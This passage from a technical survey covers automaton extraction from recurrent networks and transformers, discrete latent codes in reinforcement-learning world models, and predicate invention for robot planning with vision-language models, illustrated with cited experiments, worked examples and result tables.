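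The unfinished automata for the digits and lists agreed with their networks on all training strings, but the 134-state one for email addresses did hardly better than guessing. A time-out can mean that the network has learned something complicated, but the automaton extracted by then isn't always a usable description of it.

### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoided equivalence queries. Their method starts with a *prefix tree*, which has a separate state for every beginning of every string in a small sample. For the single string abab, the states are the empty string, a, ab, aba and abab. The network labels each state as accepting or rejecting and supplies its hidden state. The program merges two states if both of these conditions hold:

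1. Both states are accepting, or both are rejecting.
2. Their hidden states *h* and *h′* point in nearly the same direction:

$$\cos(h,h')>1-\kappa$$

Suppose the network has learned the language of ab repeated zero or more times. It accepts the empty string, ab and abab, and if their hidden states are similar, the three states in the tree merge into one. The states for a and aba also merge. The tree becomes a loop of two states, which accepts ababab even though that string wasn't in the sample. A final step removes redundant states and, unlike merging, never changes which strings the automaton accepts.

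The threshold κ was usually 0.01. At 0.5, the program merged too much, and its automaton for this language accepted only the empty string. A much stricter threshold left many redundant states, but the final step removed them. A threshold that is too strict is therefore safer than one that is too loose, at least with enough sample strings.

Merrill and Tsilivis tested their extraction program on simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units, using the Tomita languages. With 300 sample strings, the program found the correct automaton for the first six languages in all five runs. For the seventh, it found the correct automaton in three of five runs and averaged 99.6% accuracy. Grouping the hidden states with k-means clustering also worked for the first six languages but reached only 57% accuracy on the seventh.

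The networks answered perfectly after one or two passes through the training data, but further training made extraction easier. For the sixth language, extraction from a network trained for 20 passes required far fewer sample strings than extraction from one trained for two. Merrill and Tsilivis suspect that training keeps merging redundant hidden states after the answers stop improving.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched such merging happen on the parity task. They trained a recurrent network on all strings of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after every pass. The automaton first grew into a tree that memorized the training strings. Its states then began to merge until their number became finite, and at that point the network suddenly worked on much longer strings, with tests going up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of hidden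 states that merged required the same outputs after every continuation in the task.

Their explanation is that gradient descent can correct the output for one hidden state by moving that state towards a nearby one that already gives the right output. According to their theory, the states merge this way only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. The final automaton still had far more than two states, but removing the redundant ones left exactly the parity automaton.

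### Learning directly from the strings

L* can also learn from a teacher other than a neural network, if that teacher can answer its queries. Mascherbauer and Aichernig mention work in which learned automata revealed security flaws in software for encrypted connections. Learning from a fixed set of labelled strings is harder, because finding the smallest automaton that fits them is NP-hard. One option, described in *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025), is to write the problem as constraints for a solver. Another is RPNI, a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an automaton consistent with the data, according to *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (2025).

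Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, compared direct learning with extraction on real language data. A *transducer* is an automaton that writes output as it reads, for example turning "run" plus a tag for the third person into "runs". The direct learners, OSTIA and a variant called DD-OSTIA, merge states whenever no training example contradicts the merger. Ginn and colleagues instead trained a simple recurrent network, clustered its hidden states, and split any cluster that led to conflicting transitions. Averaged over languages, the shares of correct outputs on new words were:

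| Task | Languages | OSTIA (%) | DD-OSTIA (%) | From a network (%) | Written by experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting words | 22 | 16 | 17 | 76 | 90 |
| Spelling to pronunciation | 15 | 6 | 9 | 33 | – |
| Old spelling to modern | 7 | 44 | 43 | 51 | – |

The network probably helped because it kept prefixes apart when their continuations differed, even if no training example ruled out merging them. But the extraction method also used a statistical program to align input and output letters and ran the network on additional artificial inputs, so the comparison wasn't only between learners. OSTIA did better on three of the seven old-spelling datasets, even though some of its runs reached a one-day limit.

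Pronunciation was difficult because the network reads from left to right, so it has to choose a sound for the c in "cat" or "cent" before it has read the letter that determines it.

For Cebuano, the extracted transducer and the expert's were both 86.5% accurate, but one had 280 states and the other 30. They could still compute the same function, because the program that removed redundant states treated each pair of input and output letters as one symbol. It therefore treated two transducers as different if they wrote the same word at different moments. The theorem that an ordinary automaton has a unique minimal form doesn't guarantee a unique result when transducers are minimized this way.

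### What a match between automata means

Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from GRUs, and Merrill and Tsilivis used a different method to extract them from simple networks. For the first six Tomita languages, the two sets of automata are the same except that Merrill and Tsilivis left out the "dead" state, which is for strings that no continuation can make acceptable.

The networks agree in behaviour, and networks that behave the same necessarily yield minimal automata with the same vocabulary. The shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that the networks work alike internally. Van Rossem and Saxe's network had many redundant states for parity, and another network with different redundant states could yield the same two-state automaton.

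The hidden states provide more direct evidence. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained 1,350 recurrent networks on languages with known minimal automata and clustered their hidden states. In most cases, each cluster corresponded to a single state of the automaton, though several clusters could correspond to the same state. For example, a network they built by hand to imitate an automaton has one cluster for each combination of state and last symbol, so it would have four clusters for parity's two states.

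### Languages that no small automaton captures

Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on balanced parentheses, a language that isn't regular because the parentheses may nest to any depth. A finite automaton can handle only a limited depth, and nearly every counterexample raised the extracted automaton's limit by one. The automata reached depth 8, compared with 2 or 3 when the program looked for counterexamples by random sampling. The GRU hadn't learned the intended language either, since it accepted an unbalanced string.

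There is no general way to compare a recurrent network with an automaton exactly. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no program can always decide whether a network that assigns a weight to each string gives the same weights as a probabilistic finite automaton. The proof allows hidden numbers of unlimited precision. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so a network running on one has finitely many hidden states. But 100 hidden numbers of 32 bits each allow up to 2³²⁰⁰ states, far too many to list. Two extracted automata can be compared exactly, but usually only a limited search supports the claim that each one matches its network.

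These methods also assume that observations have already been turned into symbols from a small, known alphabet. If every possible picture of the two blocks counted as a symbol, the alphabet would be far too large for the table that L* fills in. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) addresses this with automata whose symbols can come from an infinite set, such as lists of real numbers. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) adapts L* to recordings of what a robot sees and does.

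### Transformers

A transformer doesn't update a hidden state from one symbol to the next, so it isn't obvious which of its numbers represent a state. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer with a continuous-state machine and then applies L*. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) instead applies the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the numbers from which the transformer computes its output. It extracts *Moore machines*, automata that can give each state any label instead of just "accept" or "reject".

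For each of seven regular languages, the researchers trained three one-layer transformers, only 16 numbers wide, on strings of 32 symbols. They recovered the intended machine from 19 of the 21 transformers, and most extractions took less than a third of a second.

Two of those 19 transformers had been trained on parity but hadn't really learned it. On strings of 100 symbols, they were right only 46% of the time near the end. They were accurate only on strings shorter than those in training, and the extraction search had evidently not reached the strings on which they failed. An exact comparison of the extracted machines would match theirs with the one from van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network, even though that network handles strings of thousands of symbols. The STRIPS models extracted from standard transformers also did better than the networks they came from.

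Extraction was more informative when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of strings containing only ones, the transformers got none of the last ten positions right on a test that included zeros. The extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions perfectly and explained the failure, because they lacked the dead state that a zero should lead to. The transformers had never needed that state in training.

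Later work tests whether a transformer contains a meaningful set of states at all. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained 15 two-layer transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states. He clustered the transformers' internal numbers into four groups and estimated how often each group follows another. The table shows how far these estimates were from the true probabilities, with lower numbers being better:

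| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the clearest case, an untrained transformer did almost as well as a trained one because the symbols alone revealed the states. Training made a measurable difference only in the middle case. When the symbols barely revealed the states, clustering did no better than shuffling, even though the trained transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible.

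A model may predict well without a compact set of states. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on similar data almost exactly matched the best predictor that uses only the last eight symbols. An automaton could implement that predictor with one state for every sequence of eight symbols. With an alphabet of six symbols, it could need 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, states to track a process that has four states.

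## Which form of discrete code helps a reinforcement learner

Extraction methods look for discrete states in a network after training. Researchers can also design a network to compute discrete codes from the start, as Latplan does with its bits, but pass the codes to another network instead of to a symbolic planner. This is common in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many such programs also train a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, so that they can practise on predictions instead of in the real environment.

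Neural networks work well with real numbers, so it isn't obvious why discrete codes should help them. A discrete symbol can also be represented in several ways. For example, the third of five symbols could be the number 3, the one-hot code 00100, or a pair of real numbers such as (0.5, −0.5). Each form identifies the symbol exactly, but a network may learn much faster from one than from another.

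### Vector quantization

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that produces symbols by *vector quantization*. It has a *codebook*, a list of learned vectors *e*. The program replaces each vector *z* from the encoder with the nearest vector in the codebook:

$$k=\arg\min_j \lVert z-e_j\rVert,\qquad z_q=e_k$$

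The symbol is the index *k*, and the decoder redraws the image from the chosen codebook vectors, usually many per image.

Choosing the nearest vector has no useful gradient. During training, the program therefore copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as if the two vectors were the same. This trick is called the *straight-through* gradient. If *x* is the image and *x̂* the redrawn version, the loss is

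$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z]-e_k\rVert^2+\beta\lVert z-\mathrm{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2$$

where sg marks a value that training treats as fixed. The three terms are the reconstruction loss, which rewards accurate redrawing, the codebook loss, which pulls the chosen codebook vector towards the encoder's output, and the commitment loss, which keeps the encoder's output close to that vector. van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25, but values from 0.1 to 2 worked about equally well.

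Suppose the codebook contains *e*₁ = (0, 0), *e*₂ = (1, 0) and *e*₃ = (0, 1), and the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances are 0.73, 0.13 and 1.13, so the symbol is 2 and the decoder receives (1, 0). The codebook loss is 0.13, and the commitment loss is a quarter of that. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the codebook loss moves *e*₂ to (0.96, 0.06).

If the reconstruction loss has a gradient of (4, −4) at the decoder's input, the straight-through gradient and the much weaker commitment loss push the encoder's output to about (0.41, 0.69). The nearest codebook vector is now *e*₃, so the same image gets a different symbol.

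Van den Oord and colleagues used 512 codebook vectors to compress colour photographs of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of symbols, which takes up about one forty-third as many bits. The reconstructed photographs were only slightly blurrier than the originals. Shorter codes can lose much more information. In *Extracting Symbolic Sequences from Visual Representations via Self-Supervised Learning*, Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz (2025) described each CIFAR-10 photograph with eight symbols. A simple classifier identified the type of object from these symbols at most 53% of the time, compared with 93% from the continuous features they were derived from.

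### Finite scalar quantization

Some codebook vectors may never be the nearest to any output, so training never moves them and they remain unused. This is called *codebook collapse*. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, avoided it by replacing the learned codebook with a fixed grid. The encoder outputs only a few numbers, typically fewer than ten, and the program limits each number to a certain range and rounds it. For an odd number of levels *L*, one version is

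$$q(x)=\mathrm{round}\left(\left\lfloor \frac{L}{2}\right\rfloor\tanh x\right)$$

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the encoder again outputs (0.8, 0.3), with five levels for the first number and three for the second. The formula gives 2 × 0.664 = 1.33 and 1 × 0.29 = 0.29, which round to 1 and 0. The grid has 5 × 3 = 15 points, each of which is a possible symbol.

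The straight-through gradient works here too, but the codebook and commitment losses are unnecessary. Mentzer and colleagues used this simpler method to generate images and estimate depth, and got competitive results. The rounding step in STRIPS-WM works much the same way.

### Dreamer's categorical codes

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn to act inside their own world models. The first version described each state with numbers drawn from bell curves. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which replaced these numbers with 32 *categorical* variables, each of which takes one of 32 values. In one-hot form, this gives 1,024 bits, exactly 32 of which are 1. For each variable, the network outputs a probability for every value and samples one, so it needs no codebook.

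The categorical version scored higher than the bell-curve version on 42 of 55 Atari games, lower on 8, and about the same on 5. Hafner and colleagues didn't know why, but offered several guesses. One was that codes consisting mostly of zeros generalize better. Another was that categorical variables suit sudden changes, such as entering a new room. Such variables can assign probability to several separate outcomes, whereas a single bell curve also covers the values in between.

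DreamerV3 kept the categorical codes and, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), switched to continuous codes and learned to collect diamonds entirely from recorded games. It also had a new architecture and training method, so its success is weak evidence about which kind of code is better.

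Agents from 2026 use both discrete and continuous codes. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) describes a driving agent that uses discrete codes and did worse with Gaussian ones. *JEDI* (2026) describes an Atari agent whose world model predicts continuous codes by gradually removing noise from them.

### Small models of small worlds

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the form of the code affects a reinforcement learner. Their agents saw small colour images of a grid and had to reach a green square. They used three grids: an empty one with 64 states, "crossing", which had a wall with a gap and 172 states, and "door key", which had 292 states and required the agent to pick up a key and open a door. In crossing and door key, each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one.

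They collected one million transitions with random actions and compared three kinds of autoencoder:

- An ordinary autoencoder produced a *dense* code, in which most numbers differ from zero.
- A second autoencoder turned each number into a blurred one-hot code. This code is *sparse*, meaning that it consists mostly of zeros, but it is still continuous.
- A VQ-VAE produced discrete symbols in one-hot form.

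After training the autoencoders, Meyer and colleagues froze them and trained a small network as a world model to predict the next code from the current code and the action. They then ran the same policy for 30 steps in the real environment and in the world model, 10,000 times each. Because an action can have several outcomes, they compared how often each state occurred rather than checking predictions one by one.

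Predictions in the empty world were nearly perfect. In the crossing and door key worlds, the models with discrete codes predicted rare events more accurately than those with continuous codes. The models with continuous codes rarely predicted that the agent would get through the gap in crossing, and they had trouble predicting that it would pick up the key or pass through the door in door key. Random actions seldom produce these events, so the data contained few examples.

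This advantage depended on the size of the world model. With enough hidden units, all the codes led to equally accurate predictions, but as the model shrank, accuracy fell faster with continuous codes. These results come from 20 runs for each setting. The discrete code's greater length doesn't explain the difference. In crossing, the discrete code had 9,216 entries and the dense code 256, but lengthening the dense code to match didn't help.

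Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of training. They built a simple version of Pac-Man on an 8-by-8 grid, with three ghosts that move at random. Each cell can look seven ways, so a two-by-two patch has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible appearances. Their categorical models treated each patch appearance as a separate symbol, which loses no information. Their continuous models predicted cell colours, and a program changed each one to the nearest colour the game allows.

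Because the researchers knew the rules of the game, they could check whether each predicted move was legal. The best categorical model predicted 64 legal steps in a row in about 86% of runs after a small amount of training. The continuous models were still behind after five times as much training. Nearly all of the gap came from predicting the ghosts, since every model learned to predict Pac-Man and the board almost perfectly one step ahead. In a three-dimensional maze, the continuous models largely caught up after more training.

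Legal moves can still have the wrong probabilities. The 86% figure comes from a model that always chose the most likely symbol, so its ghosts didn't move at random as they do in the real game. When Parisot and colleagues drew symbols at random instead, the categorical model that predicted one patch at a time had an error of 0.30 in its probabilities, slightly lower than the continuous models' 0.33 and 0.34. A categorical model that filled in the whole picture over several rounds had a much higher error of 0.67.

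### One-hot codes and codebook vectors

Meyer and colleagues gave world models the output of the same VQ-VAE in two forms, to rule out the possibility that a VQ-VAE helps because it stores different information from an ordinary autoencoder. One group of models received the codebook vector for each symbol, and the other received its one-hot code. In the earlier example, symbol 2 would have the codebook vector (1, 0) and the one-hot code 010. The codebook converts either form into the other, so both contain the same information.

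The codebook had 64 vectors of 64 numbers each, so a symbol took up 64 numbers whether it was represented by its codebook vector or by a one-hot code. The world models also had equivalent architectures. Over 20 runs, the models that used one-hot codes were far more accurate than those that used codebook vectors.

Both forms are discrete, so discreteness alone can't explain the result. Meyer and colleagues attribute it to one-hot codes being sparse and containing only zeros and ones. The two groups of models also used different losses, squared error for the codebook vectors and a classification loss for the one-hot codes. But in another test, training the one-hot models with squared error made little difference to their accuracy.

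The experiment doesn't determine whether sparsity or binary values matter more, and one plausible explanation involves neither directly. A one-hot code gives each symbol its own weights in the first layer of the world model, so the model can easily respond differently to any two symbols. A VQ-VAE learns its codebook vectors to reconstruct images, so two situations that look alike may get similar vectors even if they lead to different outcomes.

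### When symbols have an order

One-hot codes discard any order among the symbols. If A, B and C stand for low, middle and high joint angles, their one-hot codes are all √2 apart, whereas the vectors (−0.5, −0.5), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) place B between A and C.

Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, compared forms of discrete code on simulated robots that receive measurements instead of images. Their code had 512 parts, each taking one of 15 symbols, which finite scalar quantization represents as vectors on a grid. The agents failed to learn at all when the network that predicts the next state received one-hot codes instead of the grid vectors.

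In experiments that changed only the inputs of the networks that estimate rewards and choose actions, agents given one-hot codes needed no more experience than agents given grid vectors, except in a task where a humanoid had to walk. Training with one-hot codes took much longer, however, because the inputs were so large. Numbering the symbols often worked worse, since a single number can't preserve the order along both dimensions of the grid.

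Meyer and colleagues used different codes and worlds, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this one. A key is either in the agent's hand or not, while joint angles vary smoothly. Finite scalar quantization also maps similar measurements to nearby grid points, which a learned codebook doesn't guarantee. No one has tested both kinds of quantization in both kinds of world, so it's unclear which difference matters.

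Researchers also disagree about whether discreteness helps. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that discretizing the latent code did not improve performance in nine environments, but training with a classification loss did. Scannell and colleagues, however, found that learners with discrete codes needed less experience than those with continuous codes, even when trained with squared error. They attribute a further improvement to drawing the predicted states at random during training, not to the classification loss itself.

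### Adapting to a changed world

Meyer and colleagues also gave their three kinds of code to agents that learned to act without a world model. At first, the VQ-VAE did worst of the three autoencoders because it took longer to learn to reconstruct the images. The researchers then delayed training the agents until all three autoencoders reconstructed images about equally well. Agents with the discrete or sparse continuous code then needed only a third to a half as many updates as those with the dense code.

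In the next experiment, the inner walls and objects moved to random positions every 40,000 steps in crossing and every 100,000 in door key, so the agents had to keep adapting. Reaching the green square earned between 0.1 and 1 points, with more for a faster route. The table gives the average total for each layout over 30 runs, with 95% confidence intervals. "No autoencoder" means that the agent learned its code only from the rewards:

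| Code | Crossing | Door key |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 674 ± 21 | 1324 ± 64 |
| Sparse continuous | 574 ± 57 | 1033 ± 130 |
| Dense continuous | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
| No autoencoder | 28 ± 5 | 14 ± 2 |

The discrete code did best in both the crossing and door key worlds. The sparse continuous code also did better than the dense continuous code, by about two thirds of the discrete code's margin in crossing and about a third in door key. Sparsity may therefore help even when a code is continuous, though the evidence is weaker in door key, where the intervals for the two continuous codes overlap.

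After each change of layout, the VQ-VAE's reconstruction error also rose less than the other autoencoders' did, so its code suited the new layouts better. In a separate test, Meyer and colleagues varied the sparsity of the discrete code while keeping the network the same size. Agents did best when one entry in eight was a 1, and worse when more of the entries were zeros.

The rewards in the table don't reflect the slow start, because these agents also began learning to act only after the autoencoders had been trained. Meyer and colleagues argue that, over an agent's lifetime, faster adaptation makes up for the delay. A continuous code may be better for an agent that has to solve one fixed task quickly.

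### Codes trained by reward and by gradient

A VQ-VAE learns its symbols by reconstructing images. Networks can also develop symbols to complete a task, and the training signal then affects which symbols they develop. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) introduces a game in which a speaker network sees a few examples of a hidden rule for changing coloured grids, such as a rotation. The speaker sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 to an executor network, which has to apply the rule to a new grid without seeing the examples.

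Capone trained the speaker in two ways. With *reward* training, the speaker received only a score for how well the executor had done. With *gradient* training, the executor's error passed back through the symbols, using Gumbel-Softmax, and indicated how each symbol should change. The networks were otherwise the same. The table gives percentages:

| Measure | Reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| New three-step rules applied correctly | 15.8 | 19.1 |
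| Episodes in which an operation received its usual message | 87 | 56 |
| Rules identified by looking up the exact message | 9 | 22 |
| Rules identified by finding the most similar message | 9 | 42 |

The last two rows come from a harder version with 239 families of rules. When the speaker could send real-valued vectors instead of symbols, accuracy on the new three-step rules was 19.2%.

The two codes work almost equally well but have different vocabularies. Reward training produced about 50 messages for the 239 families, so many rules shared a message. Gradient training gave each family a range of similar messages, which preserved more information about the rule but made the exact message less predictable. With either code, therefore, checking whether two messages match exactly is an unreliable way to tell whether they stand for the same rule.

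Reward training was also more fragile. When rules of every length were included from the start, the speaker sent nearly the same message for all of them, and the executor got 2.3% of the new rules right. Starting with one-step rules raised this to 15.8%, and penalizing uninformative messages instead raised it to 15.0%. Gradient training worked about equally well regardless of the order of the rules.

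Capone got these results only after training the speaker's vision separately. When the speaker learned to see and communicate at the same time, accuracy was 1.7% with reward and 7.7% with gradient training. Both methods adjust a neural network by gradient descent, so the experiment compares two training signals rather than neural and rule-based learners.

### Learned codes and symbolic labels for skills

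Discrete codes can also stand for actions. Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, compared learned codes with symbolic labels on a simulated robot arm that rearranges six blocks. A neural network turns random noise and the positions of the blocks into the movements for a complete skill, such as stacking one block on another. The planner uses a world model to predict the results of different sequences of skills, runs the first skill of the best sequence, and then plans again. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues gave it four ways to specify a skill:

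- *Compressed noise* selects the skill only through the random input. It combines a vector-quantized symbol with a few real numbers.
- A *learned code* is one of 625 symbols from finite scalar quantization. A network learns it from the scenes before and after each demonstrated skill.
- An *object code* specifies which block moves, what it lands on, and roughly where. A network learns to fill in these slots from the same scenes.
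- A *symbolic label*, such as stack(A,B), comes from people, who also write its preconditions and effects.

With symbolic labels, the robot solved 93 to 96% of tasks that needed up to six skills. With the object code, it solved 92% of one-skill tasks, but its success rate on tasks of two to five skills was half to three quarters of the rate with labels. With the learned code, its success rate fell from 79% on one-skill tasks to 5% on six-skill tasks. With compressed noise, it solved 8% of one-skill tasks and none of the longer ones.

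The object code probably did better than the learned code because its meaning doesn't depend on the scene. A symbol in the learned code describes a change to the scene of the demonstration, so using it in another scene rarely produces the same skill. The object code has slots for particular objects, much like the predicate on(x,y), but people designed those slots.

The symbolic labels also benefited from the hand-written preconditions and effects, which restricted the planner to possible actions. Without them, the labels' success rate fell by 10 to 47 percentage points, depending on the length of the task. The object code had a learned filter for the same purpose, and removing it lowered the success rate by only 2 to 13 points. Most of the labels' advantage on short tasks therefore came from restricting the planner to possible actions.

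The labels also made outcomes easier to predict. Given the result of a skill, the world model ranked the right action first in 98% of cases with labels and about 60% with either learned code. A robot that chose possible actions at random solved no tasks, so knowing which actions were possible was not enough.

Success fell for every method beyond six skills. The planner kept the sequences that seemed closest to the goal, so it often discarded plans that first had to move a block out of the way. Considering eight times as many sequences didn't help.

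## Predicates proposed and checked by vision-language models

In the block-rearranging experiment, the robot did best when people wrote the labels, such as stack(A,B), and their preconditions. Several newer systems try to get words like these from a *vision-language model*, a network that is pretrained on huge numbers of images and texts and can answer questions about a picture. Such a model already connects the word "cooked" with pictures of cooked food, so a robot can start using the word after a few demonstrations. Finding out which words a particular planning problem needs is harder.

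### From demonstrations to a plan

Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, introduced pix2pred, a system that learns a PDDL-style model from pictures of someone using a robot's skills. In one test, a simulated robot has to make burgers. People supply its skills, the names of the objects, and a few predicates, such as "on" and "holding". One of these expresses the goal, that a cooked patty is somewhere above a bun. The system then works as follows:

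1. It receives twelve demonstrations, eleven that make one burger and one that makes two. Each contains a picture before and after every skill, along with the skill's name.
2. The vision-language model lists atoms that might matter in each demonstration, such as cooked(patty1). The prompt also asks for synonyms and opposites, such as grilled(patty1) and raw(patty1). A program discards atoms about objects that don't exist and replaces the remaining names with variables, which turns the atoms into predicates.
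3. The model labels every atom in every picture as true, false or unknown, and "unknown" counts as false. After the first picture, it also receives the previous picture, its previous answers and the skill in between, and it describes what changed before it answers.
4. A hill-climbing search adds one predicate at a time, always choosing the one that most improves a score. The score estimates how easily a planner could reproduce the demonstrations. The search stops when the improvement becomes too small.
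5. To score a set of predicates, the program has to learn action rules with them. It groups the transitions in which the same skill had the same effects. These effects become the add and delete lists, and atoms that were true before nearly every transition in the group become preconditions.
6. For a new task, the vision-language model labels the starting picture, and an ordinary planner finds a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

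Neural networks propose and label the atoms, and combinatorial searches choose the predicates and find the plan. Learning the rules requires only grouping and counting.

For the burgers, the search kept two new predicates, "cooked" and "empty_hands". Two of the learned rules, slightly shortened, are:

```
cook(patty, grill)
  preconditions:  on(patty,grill), clear(patty), empty_hands
  add list:       cooked(patty)
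  delete list:    none

place(patty, bun)
  preconditions:  holding(patty), cooked(patty), clear(bun), on_ground(bun)
  add list:       goal(patty,bun), on(patty,bun), clear(patty), empty_hands
  delete list:    holding(patty), clear(bun)
```

Without "cooked", the cook skill would change no atom that the planner can represent. Every patty that reached a bun in the demonstrations was already cooked, so the program would infer that putting any patty on a bun achieves the goal, and the planner would leave out the grilling step.

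The hardest test asks for six burgers without tops and starts with the robot holding a raw patty, which never happened in the demonstrations. Under the learned rules, this takes 29 skills, compared with seven for a demonstration of one burger.

A symbolic plan names skills and objects but leaves out details such as the angle of a grasp. *Bilevel planning* fills them in. At the upper level, a planner chooses the skills and objects. At the lower level, a program called a sampler suggests continuous values for each skill, and if none of them work, the planner looks for another symbolic plan. Pix2pred uses a simpler version that carries out the first suggestion without simulating it. In some of the real-robot runs, it also replanned after each skill.

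### Words that sound useful

In most domains, the vision-language model proposed more than 100 predicates. When Athalye and colleagues skipped the search and kept them all, the method failed completely, because the learned rules fitted only the training data. They also tried having the vision-language model choose the predicates. It picked useful ones like "cooked" and "chopped", but also "raw", "available" and "whole", which were redundant or had inconsistent labels. The resulting models solved fewer tasks than the models built from the search's predicates.

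The search does not remove every useless predicate. For a task with a fruit juicer, it kept twelve predicates, including "is plastic". One learned rule allows the robot to put a cup under the waste outlet only if the cup is plastic, although a glass one would work too. The search also can't recover a predicate that the vision-language model never proposed, and scoring a single set of predicates can take many seconds.

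The choice of words matters less for planning. Across three versions of the burger task, the search represented an empty hand as "empty_hands", as "clear" applied to the robot, and as a test of whether a measurement of the robot's fingers is at most 0.5. All three have the same role in the rules the versions share, so the vocabularies match in those rules after renaming, even though two of the predicates depend on the vision-language model's reading of an image and the third on a sensor.

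### New objects, rooms and goals

Athalye and colleagues also tested pix2pred on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They gave it six demonstrations of clearing and wiping a table and ten of using the juicer, all photographed from a person's point of view. For comparison, they used ViLa, in which a vision-language model looks at the images and writes the plan itself, and gave it the same demonstrations. The table shows how often each system produced a correct plan from three starting states:

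| Test | Cleaning: pix2pred | Cleaning: ViLa | Juice: pix2pred | Juice: ViLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New room | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More objects | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First new goal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second new goal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 15 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

Most of pix2pred's lead came from new goals, which required combining parts of different demonstrations. ViLa still succeeded every time on one of them. In that test, the eraser started inside a bin, so the robot had to empty the bin, wipe the table and put the eraser back. Each test had only three attempts, so small differences in success rate are weak evidence that one method is better.

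In simulation, pix2pred did better than earlier methods in four of five domains. ViLa did about as well as pix2pred on a kitchen task that takes two skills, but much worse on burger tasks that take 15 or more. When the robot started with a patty in its hand, ViLa often tried to pick up something else without first putting the patty down.

### Wrong labels

All of pix2pred's failures on the real robot, and most of those in simulation, happened because the vision-language model mislabelled an atom during a test. The vision-language model was GPT-4o in simulation and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the robot. Newer models now outperform both, so the error rate may be lower today.

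During training, pix2pred tolerates some wrong labels by treating an atom as a precondition if it was labeled true before at least 80% of the transitions in a group. Suppose an atom always holds before a skill, but the vision-language model recognizes it only 90% of the time. Over ten independent transitions, the 80% rule would keep the atom with a probability of 93%, compared with 35% (0.9¹⁰) for a rule that required it every time. But the 80% rule can also make an irrelevant atom a precondition if it happens to be true in eight of the ten cases.

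The system also discards any rule that covers less than 5% of a skill's transitions, since such rules often come from a single mislabelled picture. On the real robot, Athalye and colleagues instead required preconditions to hold every time and discarded any rule that covered less than 40% of a skill's transitions.

People helped with perception too. Spot's hand is outside its cameras' view, so Athalye and colleagues supplied the predicates "holding" and "hand empty" and excluded any proposed atom that mentioned the hand. The vision-language model couldn't reliably detect whether a cup was under the right outlet of the juicer, so the researchers marked the two regions on the table. They also wrote a description of every relevant object.

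### Training a classifier for each predicate

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) takes a different approach to unreliable labels. Its system, UniPred, uses a language model to propose predicates and a small neural network, trained on the demonstrations, to determine when each one is true.

Nobody supplies true-or-false labels for this training. Instead, the language model also proposes which skills make the predicate true and which make it false. Let *v* and *v′* be the network's outputs, between 0 and 1, before and after a skill. If the skill should make the atom true, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

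$$-\log(1-v)-\log v'$$

If the skill should make the atom false, the loss swaps *v* and *v′*. If the skill shouldn't affect the atom, the loss penalizes any difference between *v* and *v′*.

Suppose the robot picks up a toy, puts it in a box, and picks up another. "Hand empty" should be 1, 0, 1 and 0 in the four pictures. If the language model wrongly proposes that putting a toy down leaves the predicate unchanged, the predicate must be 0 in the third picture to match the second, but also 1 because the next pick-up should change it to 0. No network can output both values for the same picture, so the loss stays high. UniPred reports this to the language model as a low score, and the language model proposes another pattern.

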